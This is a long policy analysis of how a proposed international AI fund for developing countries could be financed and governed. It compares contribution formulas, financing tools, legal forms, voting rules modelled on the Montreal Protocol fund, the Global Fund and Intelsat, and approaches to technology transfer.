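The compute weights are much less reliable than the others. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes about 5% for Europe, which the table divides into four points for the EU and one for Britain. The figures for Japan and South Korea are only plausible guesses. Epoch AI's earlier count of large clusters, from May 2025, described Japan's role as marginal. The remaining tenth of the world's compute is in countries outside the group of paying states.

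Even the Chinese figure is uncertain. The May 2025 count gave China 15%, which would raise its bill from $333 million to $474 million if the other figures stayed the same. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound because so much is hidden. Epoch AI's count of chips by owner leaves out smuggled chips, which by its median estimate made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. A government could not declare smuggled chips without admitting they were in the country, and a bill that rose with each declared chip would give any state another reason not to declare them.

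Negotiators would also have to decide whether to bill states for the compute on their territory or for the compute their companies own. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it in other countries. Billing by location would charge Ireland or Malaysia for machines that belong to American firms and may serve customers elsewhere. Billing by ownership would spare the host countries that charge, and the United States would pay at least as much as it would under billing by location.

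Compute also grows too fast for a three-year scale. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that it has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate the stock grows 36-fold in three years, so about 97% of the compute in use at the end of a period would have been added after the fund set the weights. Annual updates would help, but they would make each finance ministry's bill hard to predict.

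The cost per chip is tiny. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars. If the six payers hold 90% of that total, $1 billion a year comes to about $65 a year per H100-equivalent, which the chips' owners would barely notice. But governments would get the bill under the formula, and one of them would have to ask its legislature to provide 80% of an international fund.

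The permanent members of the Security Council pay a larger share of the peacekeeping budget than of the regular UN budget because of their special position. In 2025 the American peacekeeping rate was 26.2% and the Chinese rate was 23.8%, according to United Nations figures. An AI fund could add a similar surcharge based on compute. If it gave the UN scale and compute equal weight, the United States would owe $1,626 million, China $554 million and the EU members $497 million. If compute had only a fifth of the weight, the United States would owe $1,161 million, which is close to what it would owe under a scale based on GDP. In that case GDP is the better choice, because using it doesn't require counting chips.

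All these bills assume that every listed state takes part. On the UN scale, if China stayed out and the others covered its share, the American bill would rise from $852 million to $1,148 million. If the United States stayed out instead, China would owe $1,081 million and the EU members $1,201 million. If both stayed out, the EU members would owe $1,878 million, 63% of the total. So deciding which states count as advanced can matter more than choosing between the UN scale and GDP.

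The fund could avoid that decision by applying the UN scale to all 193 members. The United States would then pay $220 million a year and China $200 million. A least developed country would pay at most $100,000 a year and could get far more back. The scale's discount for low incomes reduces contributions gradually, whereas a list of advanced states would exempt every state left off it, so charging the recipients is more reasonable than it looks. For a fund of this size, the UN scale is probably the best starting point, used as an indicative scale until states agree to something stronger, because governments have already accepted its figures and have not accepted any measure of compute.

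### Money from outside government budgets

The UN report suggests several ways to supplement ordinary grants. Some would bring in new money, and others would change the timing of payments or turn grants into loans.

The first is a voluntary levy on technology transactions. A group of large platforms would agree to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their "relevant technology transactions", or between half a cent and two and a half cents on a $50 purchase. Raising $1 billion a year would take $10 trillion of transactions at the low rate or $2 trillion at the high one. The report does not define which transactions are relevant, though the yield depends almost entirely on this definition. A base of $500 billion would bring in only $50 million to $250 million a year.

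According to the report, customers and shareholders would hardly notice. This may be too optimistic for businesses with thin margins. At the high rate, a payment company that keeps $1 of a $100 transaction would give up 5% of its fee.

The model is Unitaid, an international health agency that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. That averages roughly $130 million a year, about an eighth of what the AI fund would need. More importantly, participating governments impose the ticket charge by law, so an airline does not lose business to a rival that refuses to pay on the same route. The UN's other model, the universal service funds that extend telephone networks to poor or remote areas, generally relies on compulsory payments too. A platform that joined a voluntary levy could lose business to rivals that did not. The report also mentions small donations from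 cryptocurrency exchanges, but their income rises and falls with the market, so it would be a poor basis for multi-year grants.

Bonds would let the fund spend pledged money before governments have paid it in. Under the vaccine-bond model, governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, as treasury manager, sells bonds to investors against those pledges, and the proceeds go immediately to Gavi, the vaccine partnership. The governments' instalments then repay the bondholders. According to the UN report, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

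If donors pledge $100 million a year for ten years and investors want 4% interest, the fund could raise about $811 million immediately, ignoring fees. The remaining $189 million would pay the interest. Raising $3 billion at the start would require pledges of $370 million a year, or $3.7 billion altogether. Borrowing is worth the interest if early spending does much more good than later spending, as it can with vaccines. It is harder to justify for AI chips, which may be obsolete years before the donors finish paying for them. The UN report suggests data centres as a suitable use, and their buildings and power lines do last long enough. States can choose whether to sign, but their pledges must then bind later governments.

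Co-financing with development banks would combine the fund's grants with loans. A $20 million grant and an $80 million loan, for example, would pay for a $100 million project. Announcements might credit the fund with "mobilising" $100 million, although the recipient has to repay $80 million of it. Co-financing suits countries where computing centres can earn income to repay the loans. Few centres could do so in the least prepared countries, which the fund would help first, so the grants matter most there. The report's proposals to invest alongside private backers in local companies, and to repackage local bank loans for sale to investors, have the same limitation. By its own account, they are likely to work only after a country has reached the minimum capacity that the fund is supposed to provide.

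In a debt swap, a creditor cancels part of what a country owes, and the country spends an equivalent amount on AI infrastructure, skills or institutions. The deal can set milestones, such as a number of trained specialists or a finished national strategy. The report says swaps bring "immediate fiscal relief", but this is doubtful if the country must spend as much as it saves. The country gains if it can spread the spending over more years or pay in its own currency. But a government that owed $100 million and would realistically have repaid only $40 million would be worse off if it had to spend $100 million on AI.

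Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would grant debt relief to countries that meet development targets agreed beforehand. This rewards results, but countries would first have to fund the work themselves. These debt swaps could suit China, a major creditor of developing countries, because it could contribute without accepting the label of an advanced state. However, the relief would go to countries with large debts to willing creditors, and those may not be the countries least prepared for AI.

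### A share of extreme profits

The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out at Oxford in 2020, is a different kind of pledge. An AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed a set percentage of the world's economic output. The rate rises in steps as profits grow, as income tax does with income. The promise costs almost nothing when a company signs it, so companies may agree while none of them knows which, if any, will become that rich.

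Suppose a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output and 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the first threshold is about $120 billion. A company earning $200 billion would owe 1% of the $80 billion above that threshold, or $800 million a year, which is close to the United States' bill in the compute column. A few technology companies already earn more than $100 billion a year, so they are closer to the threshold than they were in 2020 and have less reason to sign.

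A windfall clause cannot provide the fund's first $3 billion on a timetable, because nobody knows when payments would begin. A company could also move profits into a subsidiary that had not signed, or persuade the other parties to change the terms. OpenAI dropped a similar commitment when it restructured in 2025. It had limited its investors' returns, with anything above the limit going to its non-profit parent. No leading developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. Such a clause could usefully supplement regular contributions to the fund, but would be a poor substitute for them.

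### Pledges that never arrive

Any voluntary AI fund should expect some pledges to go unpaid, as happened to the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. The United States pledged $3 billion in 2014 and had paid $1 billion when Donald Trump first took office in 2017 and stopped the payments. The Biden administration paid another $1 billion in 2023 and pledged $3 billion more. In early 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the $4 billion still unpaid, out of $6 billion pledged in all.

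The damage from such a cancellation depends on the formula. If the United States again failed to pay two-thirds of its share, an AI fund on the UN scale would lose $568 million, or 19% of its money, while a fund weighted by compute would lose $1.6 billion, more than half. Velasco and colleagues list reliance on a few donors as one of the main ways international funds fail, which is a strong practical argument against the compute formula, however fair it may be. A year's reserve can cover late payments but not the loss of a donor that owed most of the budget.

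The fund can protect recipients by promising only money that it holds or that a donor has signed an agreement to pay, though it will then start more slowly and have less to announce. It also has to decide in advance whether the other states will cover the gap if one doesn't pay its share. If they do, each state has less reason to pay first. It is probably better to reduce the programme instead, although this is unpleasant for the recipients.

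Some funds are announced without a pledge from any particular contributor. The $60 billion African fund would be 20 times the size of the one Guterres wants and 150 times what Current AI started with. It was announced at a summit in Kigali, but ten months later, in February 2026, Velasco and colleagues still described it as proposed, and no list of contributors is publicly known. No one has defaulted, since no particular contributor had promised to pay. An announcement should count towards the total only when it names the payer, the amount and the date.

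### What a cloud credit is worth

In-kind contributions can be worth less than their stated value even when the donor delivers everything it promised. Cloud credits are the most important case, because a company can value them at its list price, which large customers seldom pay.

In an example with invented prices, a donor gives credits for 10 million hours on AI chips. The list price is $4 an hour, so the donor reports a contribution of $40 million. The full cost of providing the hours, including chips, buildings, electricity and staff, is $1.60 an hour, or $16 million. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the extra cost may be only 40 cents an hour, or $4 million. If the recipients use only 6 million hours before the credits expire, the full cost of what they received is $9.6 million, less than a quarter of the reported figure.

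When a formula sets each state's bill, the way credits are valued affects whether the division is fair. If South Korea paid its $91 million bill on the UN scale entirely in credits at these list prices, supplying them would cost the providers about $36 million, and a country that paid in cash would have good reason to complain.

Cost is the fairest way to compare what the payers contribute, but it does not measure what the gift is worth to the recipient. If another company sells the same chip-hour for $2.50, the 10 million hours save the recipient at most $25 million. They are worth less than that if the recipient would rather have spent the money on teachers or a better power supply. A sensible rule would count only the hours used and value them at the provider's full cost or the best available market price, whichever is lower.

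Under this rule, some of what the UN report calls in-kind support would be valued at zero. A company that sells its services at cost, as the report allows, has given nothing away, though the buyer may still pay less than the market price. The rule works badly for datasets and model weights, because a copy costs almost nothing to make but can be extremely useful. The fund should record those separately and not let them reduce a state's cash bill.

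The paying states would also have to decide whether a company's credits count toward its government's share. If an American company donates credits, the US government may want to deduct them from its own share, although its taxpayers have paid nothing. If the government buys the credits and passes them on, taxpayers do pay, but much of the money goes to a domestic firm that may gain a long-term customer abroad. A fund that received the same sum in cash could ask several providers to bid for the work.

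## Choosing the fund's legal form and its voting rules

Before a government pays into a fund, its lawyers want to know who will hold the money and how the government can withdraw, which depends on the fund's legal form. Ministers tend to care more about the voting rules, which determine who can refuse a grant. Negotiators can combine almost any legal form with almost any voting rule. The Pandemic Fund, for example, sits inside the World Bank, where votes are based on shareholdings, but its own board has equal numbers of seats for contributing and recipient governments.

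### Five legal forms

| Form | How it starts | Who holds the money | Who can sue | How a payer leaves | Time to first grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN multi-partner trust fund | UN agencies sign a memorandum and each donor signs a standard agreement | A UN office, as administrative agent | Almost nobody, since the UN has immunity in national courts | Short notice, or no new pledge | Weeks or months |
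| Fund hosted by a development bank | The bank's board approves it | The bank, as trustee | Outsiders, in rare cases | No new pledge, though signed pledges stay due | About a year |
| Independent foundation | Founders register it under one country's law | The foundation, or a bank acting for it | Anyone with a claim, unless the host country grants immunity | No new pledge | About a year |
| Treaty body | States sign and ratify a treaty | The body or its treasurer | Rarely outsiders; member states may have arbitration | Formal notice, often a year | Usually several years |
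| Club of states | A few governments sign an agreement and admit others later | A member's agency or company, or a joint body | Depends on who owns the assets | Whatever the members agreed | Months, if they agree already |

The UN trust fund is the quickest to set up. An office in the UN Development Programme usually acts as administrative agent, signing the agreements, keeping the accounts and releasing money when a steering committee tells it to. The UN opened one for COVID-19 in spring 2020, within about a month of the World Health Organization calling the outbreak a pandemic. The agent normally charges 1%, and the agencies that carry out the projects commonly charge another 7% for overheads, so a little over $92 of every $100 reaches the projects.

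A bigger worry is that these funds mostly pay UN agencies, which is one reason the High-level Advisory Body wanted a new fund.

A fund housed in a development bank could use the bank's existing accountants and procurement rules. The World Bank's board approved the Pandemic Fund, which the bank hosts, in June 2022, and the first grants followed about a year later. Development banks have less legal protection than the UN, however. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, did not have absolute immunity from a suit by Indian villagers over a coal plant. The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that the conduct at issue had mostly taken place in India.

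A foundation suits a fund whose board will include companies and charities as voting members, which governments seldom allow in a treaty body. It is also the easiest legal form to sue, which could matter for AI. If the fund paid for a dataset that contained copyrighted books, the publishers could sue an ordinary foundation in the local courts. A UN trust fund would probably be protected from such a suit, which would be good for the fund but unfair to the publishers.

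Governments that want a new treaty for assessed contributions have to accept a delay of several years. If contributions stay voluntary, a treaty probably wouldn't add enough to justify the wait. None of the five legal forms can stop a contributor from leaving, and they differ mainly in how much warning the other contributors get.

### Equal seats in the Multilateral Fund

The best-known precedent for equal votes between payers and recipients is the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. The 1987 protocol commits countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries had caused little of the damage and did not want to pay to fix it, so in 1990 the parties agreed to create the fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. Its first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries such as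 China and India joined, which both did.

The parties started an interim fund in January 1991, 19 months before the treaty amendment that created the fund came into force. An AI fund could also start on an interim basis if its members eventually wanted a treaty.

An Executive Committee of 14 governments runs the fund, seven from developed countries and seven from developing ones, and the chair alternates between the two groups each year. The committee tries for consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority of each group. With everyone present, that means ten votes, with at least four from each group. By most accounts the committee has never had to vote, which could mean that the rule works well or that members avoid testing it.

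A formula sets what each developed country owes, and each country may deliver up to 20% of its share through its own projects in developing countries. The UN Environment Programme acts as treasurer, and four agencies, including the World Bank, help governments prepare and carry out the projects. Payment has been good, though Russia and several other former Soviet states left much of their early share unpaid. For 2024 to 2026 the parties agreed on $965 million, the largest replenishment up to then, and they were due to settle the sum for 2027 to 2029 in late 2026. At roughly $320 million a year, the fund is about a third the size of an AI fund that would spend $3 billion over three years.

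Countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol controls, partly because chemical companies had found substitutes and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. But it is difficult to imagine developing countries meeting their deadlines without the fund's money.

Recipients in the ozone talks also had bargaining power. The amended protocol acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on financial help and technology transfer, so if donors had stopped paying, recipients would have had an excuse to keep using chemicals that harmed everyone. Recipients of an AI fund have no comparable threat. Copying the seven-and-seven committee would give them the same votes as recipients have in the Multilateral Fund, but much less bargaining power.

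### Donors, recipients and experts in the AIDS fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria (the AIDS fund) is far larger. It has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries, according to the UN report on financing AI. It is a Swiss foundation and started quickly. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for such a fund in April 2001, the foundation existed by January 2002, and its board approved the first grants that April.

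The board has 20 voting seats. Donors hold ten, of which eight are for governments, one is for companies and one is for private foundations. The "implementers" hold the other ten, with seven for governments of developing countries and three for non-governmental organisations and people living with the diseases. Most seats represent several governments or groups, which have to agree on a shared position. If the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each side, so any four seats on either side can block it.

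Most of the hard decisions come before the board meets. A national committee of officials, charities, patients and others writes the application. A Technical Review Panel of independent specialists then judges whether the plan is sound and sends it back if not. The fund's staff negotiate the details of the applications that pass, and the board gives final approval. Later payments depend on whether the country meets its targets and can account for the money.

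Expert review makes it harder for a donor to reward an ally by funding a bad project, or for a recipient government to get money for a minister's pet scheme. But countries with few specialists often need consultants to write an application that the reviewers will accept, and the countries least prepared for AI would be in that position.

Holding half the board's votes did not protect recipients when money ran short. In 2025 the AIDS fund cut about $1.4 billion from grants already under way because it could not count on donors' pledges. That November it raised about $11.3 billion for its next three years, against a target of $18 billion. Donors can also act outside the board. Germany and Sweden held back payments in 2011 after reports of fraud in a few countries, and the fund tightened its controls.

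### Votes by investment in Intelsat

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, gave members votes according to how much they invested. It began in August 1964, when eleven countries signed an interim agreement that took effect at once, and its first satellite was in orbit by the following April. The interim organisation had no legal personality. Its members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to their investment, and Comsat, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

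Comsat began with 61% of the votes, so the other members could not outvote it. It could settle routine matters alone, but on important ones it needed the support of other members who together held at least 12.5% of the votes.

The other members accepted this partly because the agreement was temporary, and they got better terms in a permanent one that took effect in 1973. Each member's investment share, and therefore its vote, was then based on its use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but at most three governors, regardless of how many votes they had. The second option prevented three large investors from blocking everyone else.

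Weighting votes by investment was reasonable for Intelsat because members bought a service from it and earned a return on their capital. A country that used the satellites more also risked more money on them. In a grant fund, the countries that would use the money most pay nothing in, so the same rule would leave them without a vote.

### Forethought's version

The research group Forethought has adapted Intelsat to AI in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Building AGI is very different from helping other states catch up, as the fund would, but the proposal is the most detailed recent plan for dividing votes between an AI leader and its partners.

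It would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning roughly those that do not train very large models without permission or attack members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

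Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model's weights or whether to exclude a would-be member, would need two-thirds. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the eight other founders would together have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision.

However, if companies bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take major decisions alone as well. The summary of the proposal would prevent this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

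Forethought also proposes physical checks. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would hold part of the key to the encrypted model weights if the technology allowed. These checks may matter more than the votes, since a country that has built AGI on its own soil could ignore a vote. The United States might well refuse to allow them, as Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in its footnotes.

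Poor countries get benefits from this plan but hardly any power. Half of the reserved equity is divided equally, which gives each country about 0.03%. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, and even India would have only about 1% of the equity after adding its share of the half divided by population. The author acknowledges that most of the world's people would be under-represented, but defends the plan as perhaps the most that the United States would accept. The author has also become more hesitant about whether an international AGI project is desirable at all.

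Like the first Intelsat agreement, the treaty would be temporary. The members would replace it within five years of building AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat while it still needed foreign partners to carry calls at the other end, but it might not need foreign partners after AGI, which makes the precedent less reassuring.

### One grant under each set of rules

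Suppose five countries in southern Africa ask for $40 million to build a regional computing centre, and the cheapest bid uses Chinese chips. The United States, Japan and Britain object. China, South Korea, the EU governments and all the recipient states are in favour.

In a hypothetical vote under the Multilateral Fund's rules, the United States, China, Japan, Britain, South Korea, France and Germany hold the seven payers' seats. Four payers, including South Korea, and all seven recipients vote for a grant, which passes with 11 votes out of 14. If South Korea voted against it instead, the grant would still have ten votes, enough for two-thirds overall, but it would fail because it would no longer have a majority of the payers.

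Under the AIDS fund's rules, the application would go to the technical panel first. If the panel found that the site had no reliable electricity, the board would have nothing to vote on. If the panel approved, the donor side's ten votes would belong to the same seven governments, Italy, a seat for companies and a seat for foundations. Seven would be in favour, just enough to pass. An American cloud company that had lost the bid could change the result if it represented companies on the board.

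If the payers had votes in proportion to their contributions on the UN scale, and the fund used Intelsat's permanent rules from 1973, the three objectors would have 42.5% of the votes and the supporters would fall short of two-thirds. The grant would still pass because only three governors would oppose it, but a fourth objector would stop it. The recipients would invest nothing and have no vote.

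The American objection would block the grant under Intelsat's original shares and under Forethought's, where the United States has 52% and such grants are not on the list of major decisions.

| Rules | Payers needed to block the grant | Recipients needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Four of seven | Four of seven |
| AIDS fund | Four of ten donor seats | Four of ten implementer seats |
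| Intelsat from 1973 | Four, with more than a third of the votes | Cannot block without investing |
| Intelsat in 1964 | The United States alone | Cannot block |
| Forethought | The United States alone | Cannot block |

Under the Multilateral Fund's rules, any five members can also block a grant, whichever side they come from, because the remaining votes fall short of two-thirds.

The recipients' power to block individual grants matters less than their votes on the rules for all grants, because a country can usually turn down an offer it dislikes but can't opt out of the rules. These rules cover which countries are eligible, whether recipients must buy from the donors' companies, and what happens to a grant if the government changes.

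### The governance of the proposed Global Fund for AI

In his 2025 report, Guterres outlined a pooled fund modelled on UN multi-partner trust funds. An administrative agent would run it, and a steering committee of donors, UN bodies, representatives of the beneficiaries and others would guide its decisions. Independent technical panels would assess the investments. Smaller donors and civil society would advise through a separate group, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". The fund would pay out quickly, work towards fixed goals and close once it had met them.

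The UN report gives neither the number of seats nor a voting rule, so it is unclear who could block the computing centre. UN steering committees usually decide by consensus. If this one did too, and the United States had a seat, its objection alone could hold up the grant. The United States would then have a stronger position than under the Multilateral Fund's rules, even without a formal veto.

The design takes its legal form from the UN and its expert review from the AIDS fund. It guarantees recipients less representation than either the AIDS fund or the Multilateral Fund does, because "representatives of beneficiaries" could mean two seats out of 15. But elsewhere in the report, Guterres presents the AIDS fund as a model and suggests a board with "balanced representation". Governments that want equal seats could fairly cite that passage.

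Giving UN bodies a place on the committee could create a conflict of interest. In most trust funds of this type, the same agencies receive the money, so they would be helping to choose projects they hoped to run. It would be easy to add a rule that they leave the room or sit without a vote. The report also calls for contributions and decisions to be public but for financial reporting "in the aggregate", so an outsider might learn who won a grant but not how the winner spent it.

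An end date makes the fund easier to agree to, because donors know they are not founding another permanent agency and a bad voting rule does limited damage over four years. But temporary funds tend to last. The Multilateral Fund began as an interim arrangement and is now in its thirty-sixth year. A computing centre also needs electricity, repairs and staff for as long as it runs, and a fund that had closed could not pay for them.

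The choice of agent is also open. Guterres sees room for partnerships with development banks on the fund's "governance and operation". A bank as trustee, with a separate board, would probably be better if much of the money went to governments rather than UN agencies.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started a treaty body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Guterres attended the ceremony, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

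Five more countries, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, and together have about 40% of the world's people. The United States, India, Japan and every EU country are absent.

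The organisation may not legally exist yet, because its agreement takes effect after three ratifications and only China's is known. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of the then 38 founding members to approve.

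Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. The agreement creates a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 38 founding members joined, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision. China would have no formal veto, but any 13 members could block a decision if all 38 voted.

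Magliveras worries about the early period. With only three members, two would make a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other's vote might be enough to carry a decision. The problem would soon end if other signatories ratified, but the first few members could set the budget rules and procedures before most of the others joined.

The agreement provides for a budget, but no figure is public. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and a lower one for the least developed countries. The Council may also take account of a member's level of development and capacity to pay. Outside governments, companies and individuals can contribute if the Council agrees and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. The organisation can also earn revenue from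 joint projects. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

Magliveras describes no separate fund for grants. The agreement's functions include capacity-building, cooperation on open-source AI and a platform to match members' needs with suppliers. For now, the agreement is therefore closer to the UN's plan for matching donated goods and services than to the UN's planned fund. The Council could create a subsidiary body to give grants if someone funded it.

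Equal votes may matter less here than in a fund with several rich donors. China is the host and the only member with a large AI industry, so other members that want chips or models will mostly ask Chinese companies for them. Small states could outvote China on a policy and still depend on it for equipment. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will produce real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese-led standards.

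### Donor control and recipient ownership

Most funds promise what aid professionals call "recipient ownership," which means letting the countries that receive help decide what it is for. How much voting power an AI fund should give those countries depends a good deal on what the fund gives away.

The best case for donor control starts with donors' ability to leave. If the board regularly overrules them, the fund will soon have little to spend. Legislators in donor countries also have to explain to taxpayers where the money went, and they can't do so honestly if they had no say. Recipient governments, moreover, may not act in the interests of the people the fund should help. A ministry that asks for computing power for hospitals may use it to monitor the opposition. If the fund handed over model weights, the board could not recover them by a later vote.

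The payers, however, have products to sell. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a board controlled by the main payers would consist largely of the suppliers' own governments. They would be strongly tempted to fund cloud contracts with those companies and call it technology transfer. Recipients are more likely to notice when a project does not fit their needs, and to maintain one they chose. Since July 2026 they can also go elsewhere. A government with no vote in a Western-funded scheme may prefer an organisation in Shanghai where it has the same vote as China, even if that vote gives it less influence than it appears to.

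The AIDS fund is good evidence that donors will pay large sums without a majority on the board, though health may be a special case, because voters in rich countries can see what a malaria drug is for. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, uses a compromise. If its council cannot agree, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of donors who account for 60% of the contributions. This protects big donors more than the Multilateral Fund's rule does. On the UN-scale shares above, if the United States, Japan and Britain opposed the computing centre, its supporters would account for only 57.5% of the contributions, so the three could block it under the Facility's rule but not under the Multilateral Fund's.

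The best arrangement for a fund that gives grants is probably equal seats for donors and recipients, with decisions requiring a majority of each, and an expert panel like the AIDS fund's. Donors give up fairly little influence by accepting equal seats, because they can still pay less at the next replenishment. But that doesn't help them once the fund has handed over something it cannot take back. If the scheme shared the weights of powerful models, the states that supplied them would have good reason to demand a veto over each release, and the recipients would have equally good reason to keep those decisions away from the board that awards the grants.

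## Spending the fund on technology transfer

After a board approves a grant, the country has to turn the money into something it can keep using. The fund could pay for equipment, open models, data, ways of testing AI systems, and engineers who know how to run those systems. All of these depend on other things that the country must already have or get from the same grant.

### What each kind of transfer needs

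Equipment is the easiest thing to buy, but it needs steady power, cooling, spare parts and someone to repair it. Most of the labour for installing data centres in Africa comes from abroad, according to *Africa's AI Moment*, from the UN Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP plans to train local electricians and technicians. It also expects green technology to cut operating costs at its own African computing hubs by up to $600,000 a year, so the hubs must be expensive to run without it.

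Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are good enough for most of what a poor country would want from AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model in September was three points behind the leading closed one, at 60% of the price. Somebody still has to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on local examples for a particular job or language. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla checked came with the full account of training data that the strict definition of open source requires, so engineers can adapt these models but cannot rebuild them or find out exactly what they were trained on.

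A country can do this work on someone else's computer. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* reports that Crane AI Labs, an African language-technology company, used the Italian supercomputer Leonardo to process Luganda, a language of Uganda. The company could use the machine because it already had the engineers and the language material.

Data is probably the best use of the money. The UN's scientific panel on AI concluded in its November 2026 brief that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value and attract the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). A good set of recordings in a language with few speakers will still be useful after several generations of chips have been replaced. The panel also found that developers can adapt language models at modest cost using open models, rented compute and carefully chosen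 local data.

Making those recordings is slow and takes more organising than outsiders expect. FAIR Forward's *Lessons Learned* (2026), a German aid programme's account of its AI work in Africa and Asia since 2019, describes speech projects in which participation depended largely on travel arrangements. Women often couldn't make the journey, so the team looked into a mobile studio. Some communities also feared that foreign companies would take their data and give nothing back. A "share-alike" licence requires anyone who builds on the data to release the result on the same terms. This offers some protection, but it is hard to enforce and may put off large companies whose products would reach more people.

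Evaluation methods cost little to transfer but are easily overlooked. In some languages with little training data, users can get around a model's safety protections more easily than in English, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary of the panel's brief. A ministry can detect this only if native speakers write the tests. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that the panel wants this testing, including in dialects, done before a public service adopts a model. Rich countries don't set a strong example. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have a body responsible for AI in government, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

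Engineering know-how is the hardest to transfer because much of it is never written down. People learn it by fixing real systems alongside someone more experienced, and they keep it only if they find a job that uses it.

The panel found documented benefits from AI built for specific tasks in health and agriculture. This is good evidence that the tools can work, but weaker evidence for a fund, because a tool that works in a well-run project may not keep working in a ministry with no engineers to maintain it.

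### The five tiers and the minimum capacity

The five tiers in the UN report also show what kind of help a country needs at each stage.

| Tier | What the country has | What it needs to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 0, AI nascent | Weak power and internet, very little expertise or structured data, usually no strategy | The minimum capacity, a strategy with a timetable, a national AI centre |
| 1, AI experimenters | Basic compute in universities or ministries, pilot projects, a few specialists | More compute, priority sectors, uses that prove their value |
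| 2, AI ready | Mid-sized national computing, some start-ups, a strategy in progress | Larger infrastructure, money for start-ups, laws on privacy and discrimination |
| 3, AI-enabled | Wide use in government and business, stable power and internet | The ability to train large models, advanced hardware, frontier research |
| 4, AI developers | Its own large models and a lot of domestic compute | Foreign data, partners and markets |

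The tiers have no numerical cut-offs, so a government near the bottom boundary has a reason to describe itself as less prepared than it is. The table can also be read as suggesting that every country should move up the tiers, whereas the scientific panel thinks the choice of technology should depend on the problem, the resources and the country's own priorities. On that view, a country could reasonably stop at tier 2 and spend the rest of its money on something else.

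A country needs a minimum capacity to move out of tier 0, which includes skills, compute and a national strategy. That capacity should let it run safe experiments, write sensible rules and keep some of its graduates.

Guterres expects this minimum to be similar in size in every country at first. That is plausible for a team that writes a strategy or tests models, since a small country needs nearly as many specialists as a large one, but not for data and training, since Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and the Democratic Republic of the Congo has more than 100 million people and over 200 languages.

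### A budget for one country

If the fund divided $1 billion to $3 billion equally among the 48 vulnerable states outside Africa that other funding may miss, each would get roughly $21 million to $63 million. These figures give a useful sense of scale, but an actual equal split would make little sense because the UN's category of vulnerable countries includes Singapore, which is wealthy.

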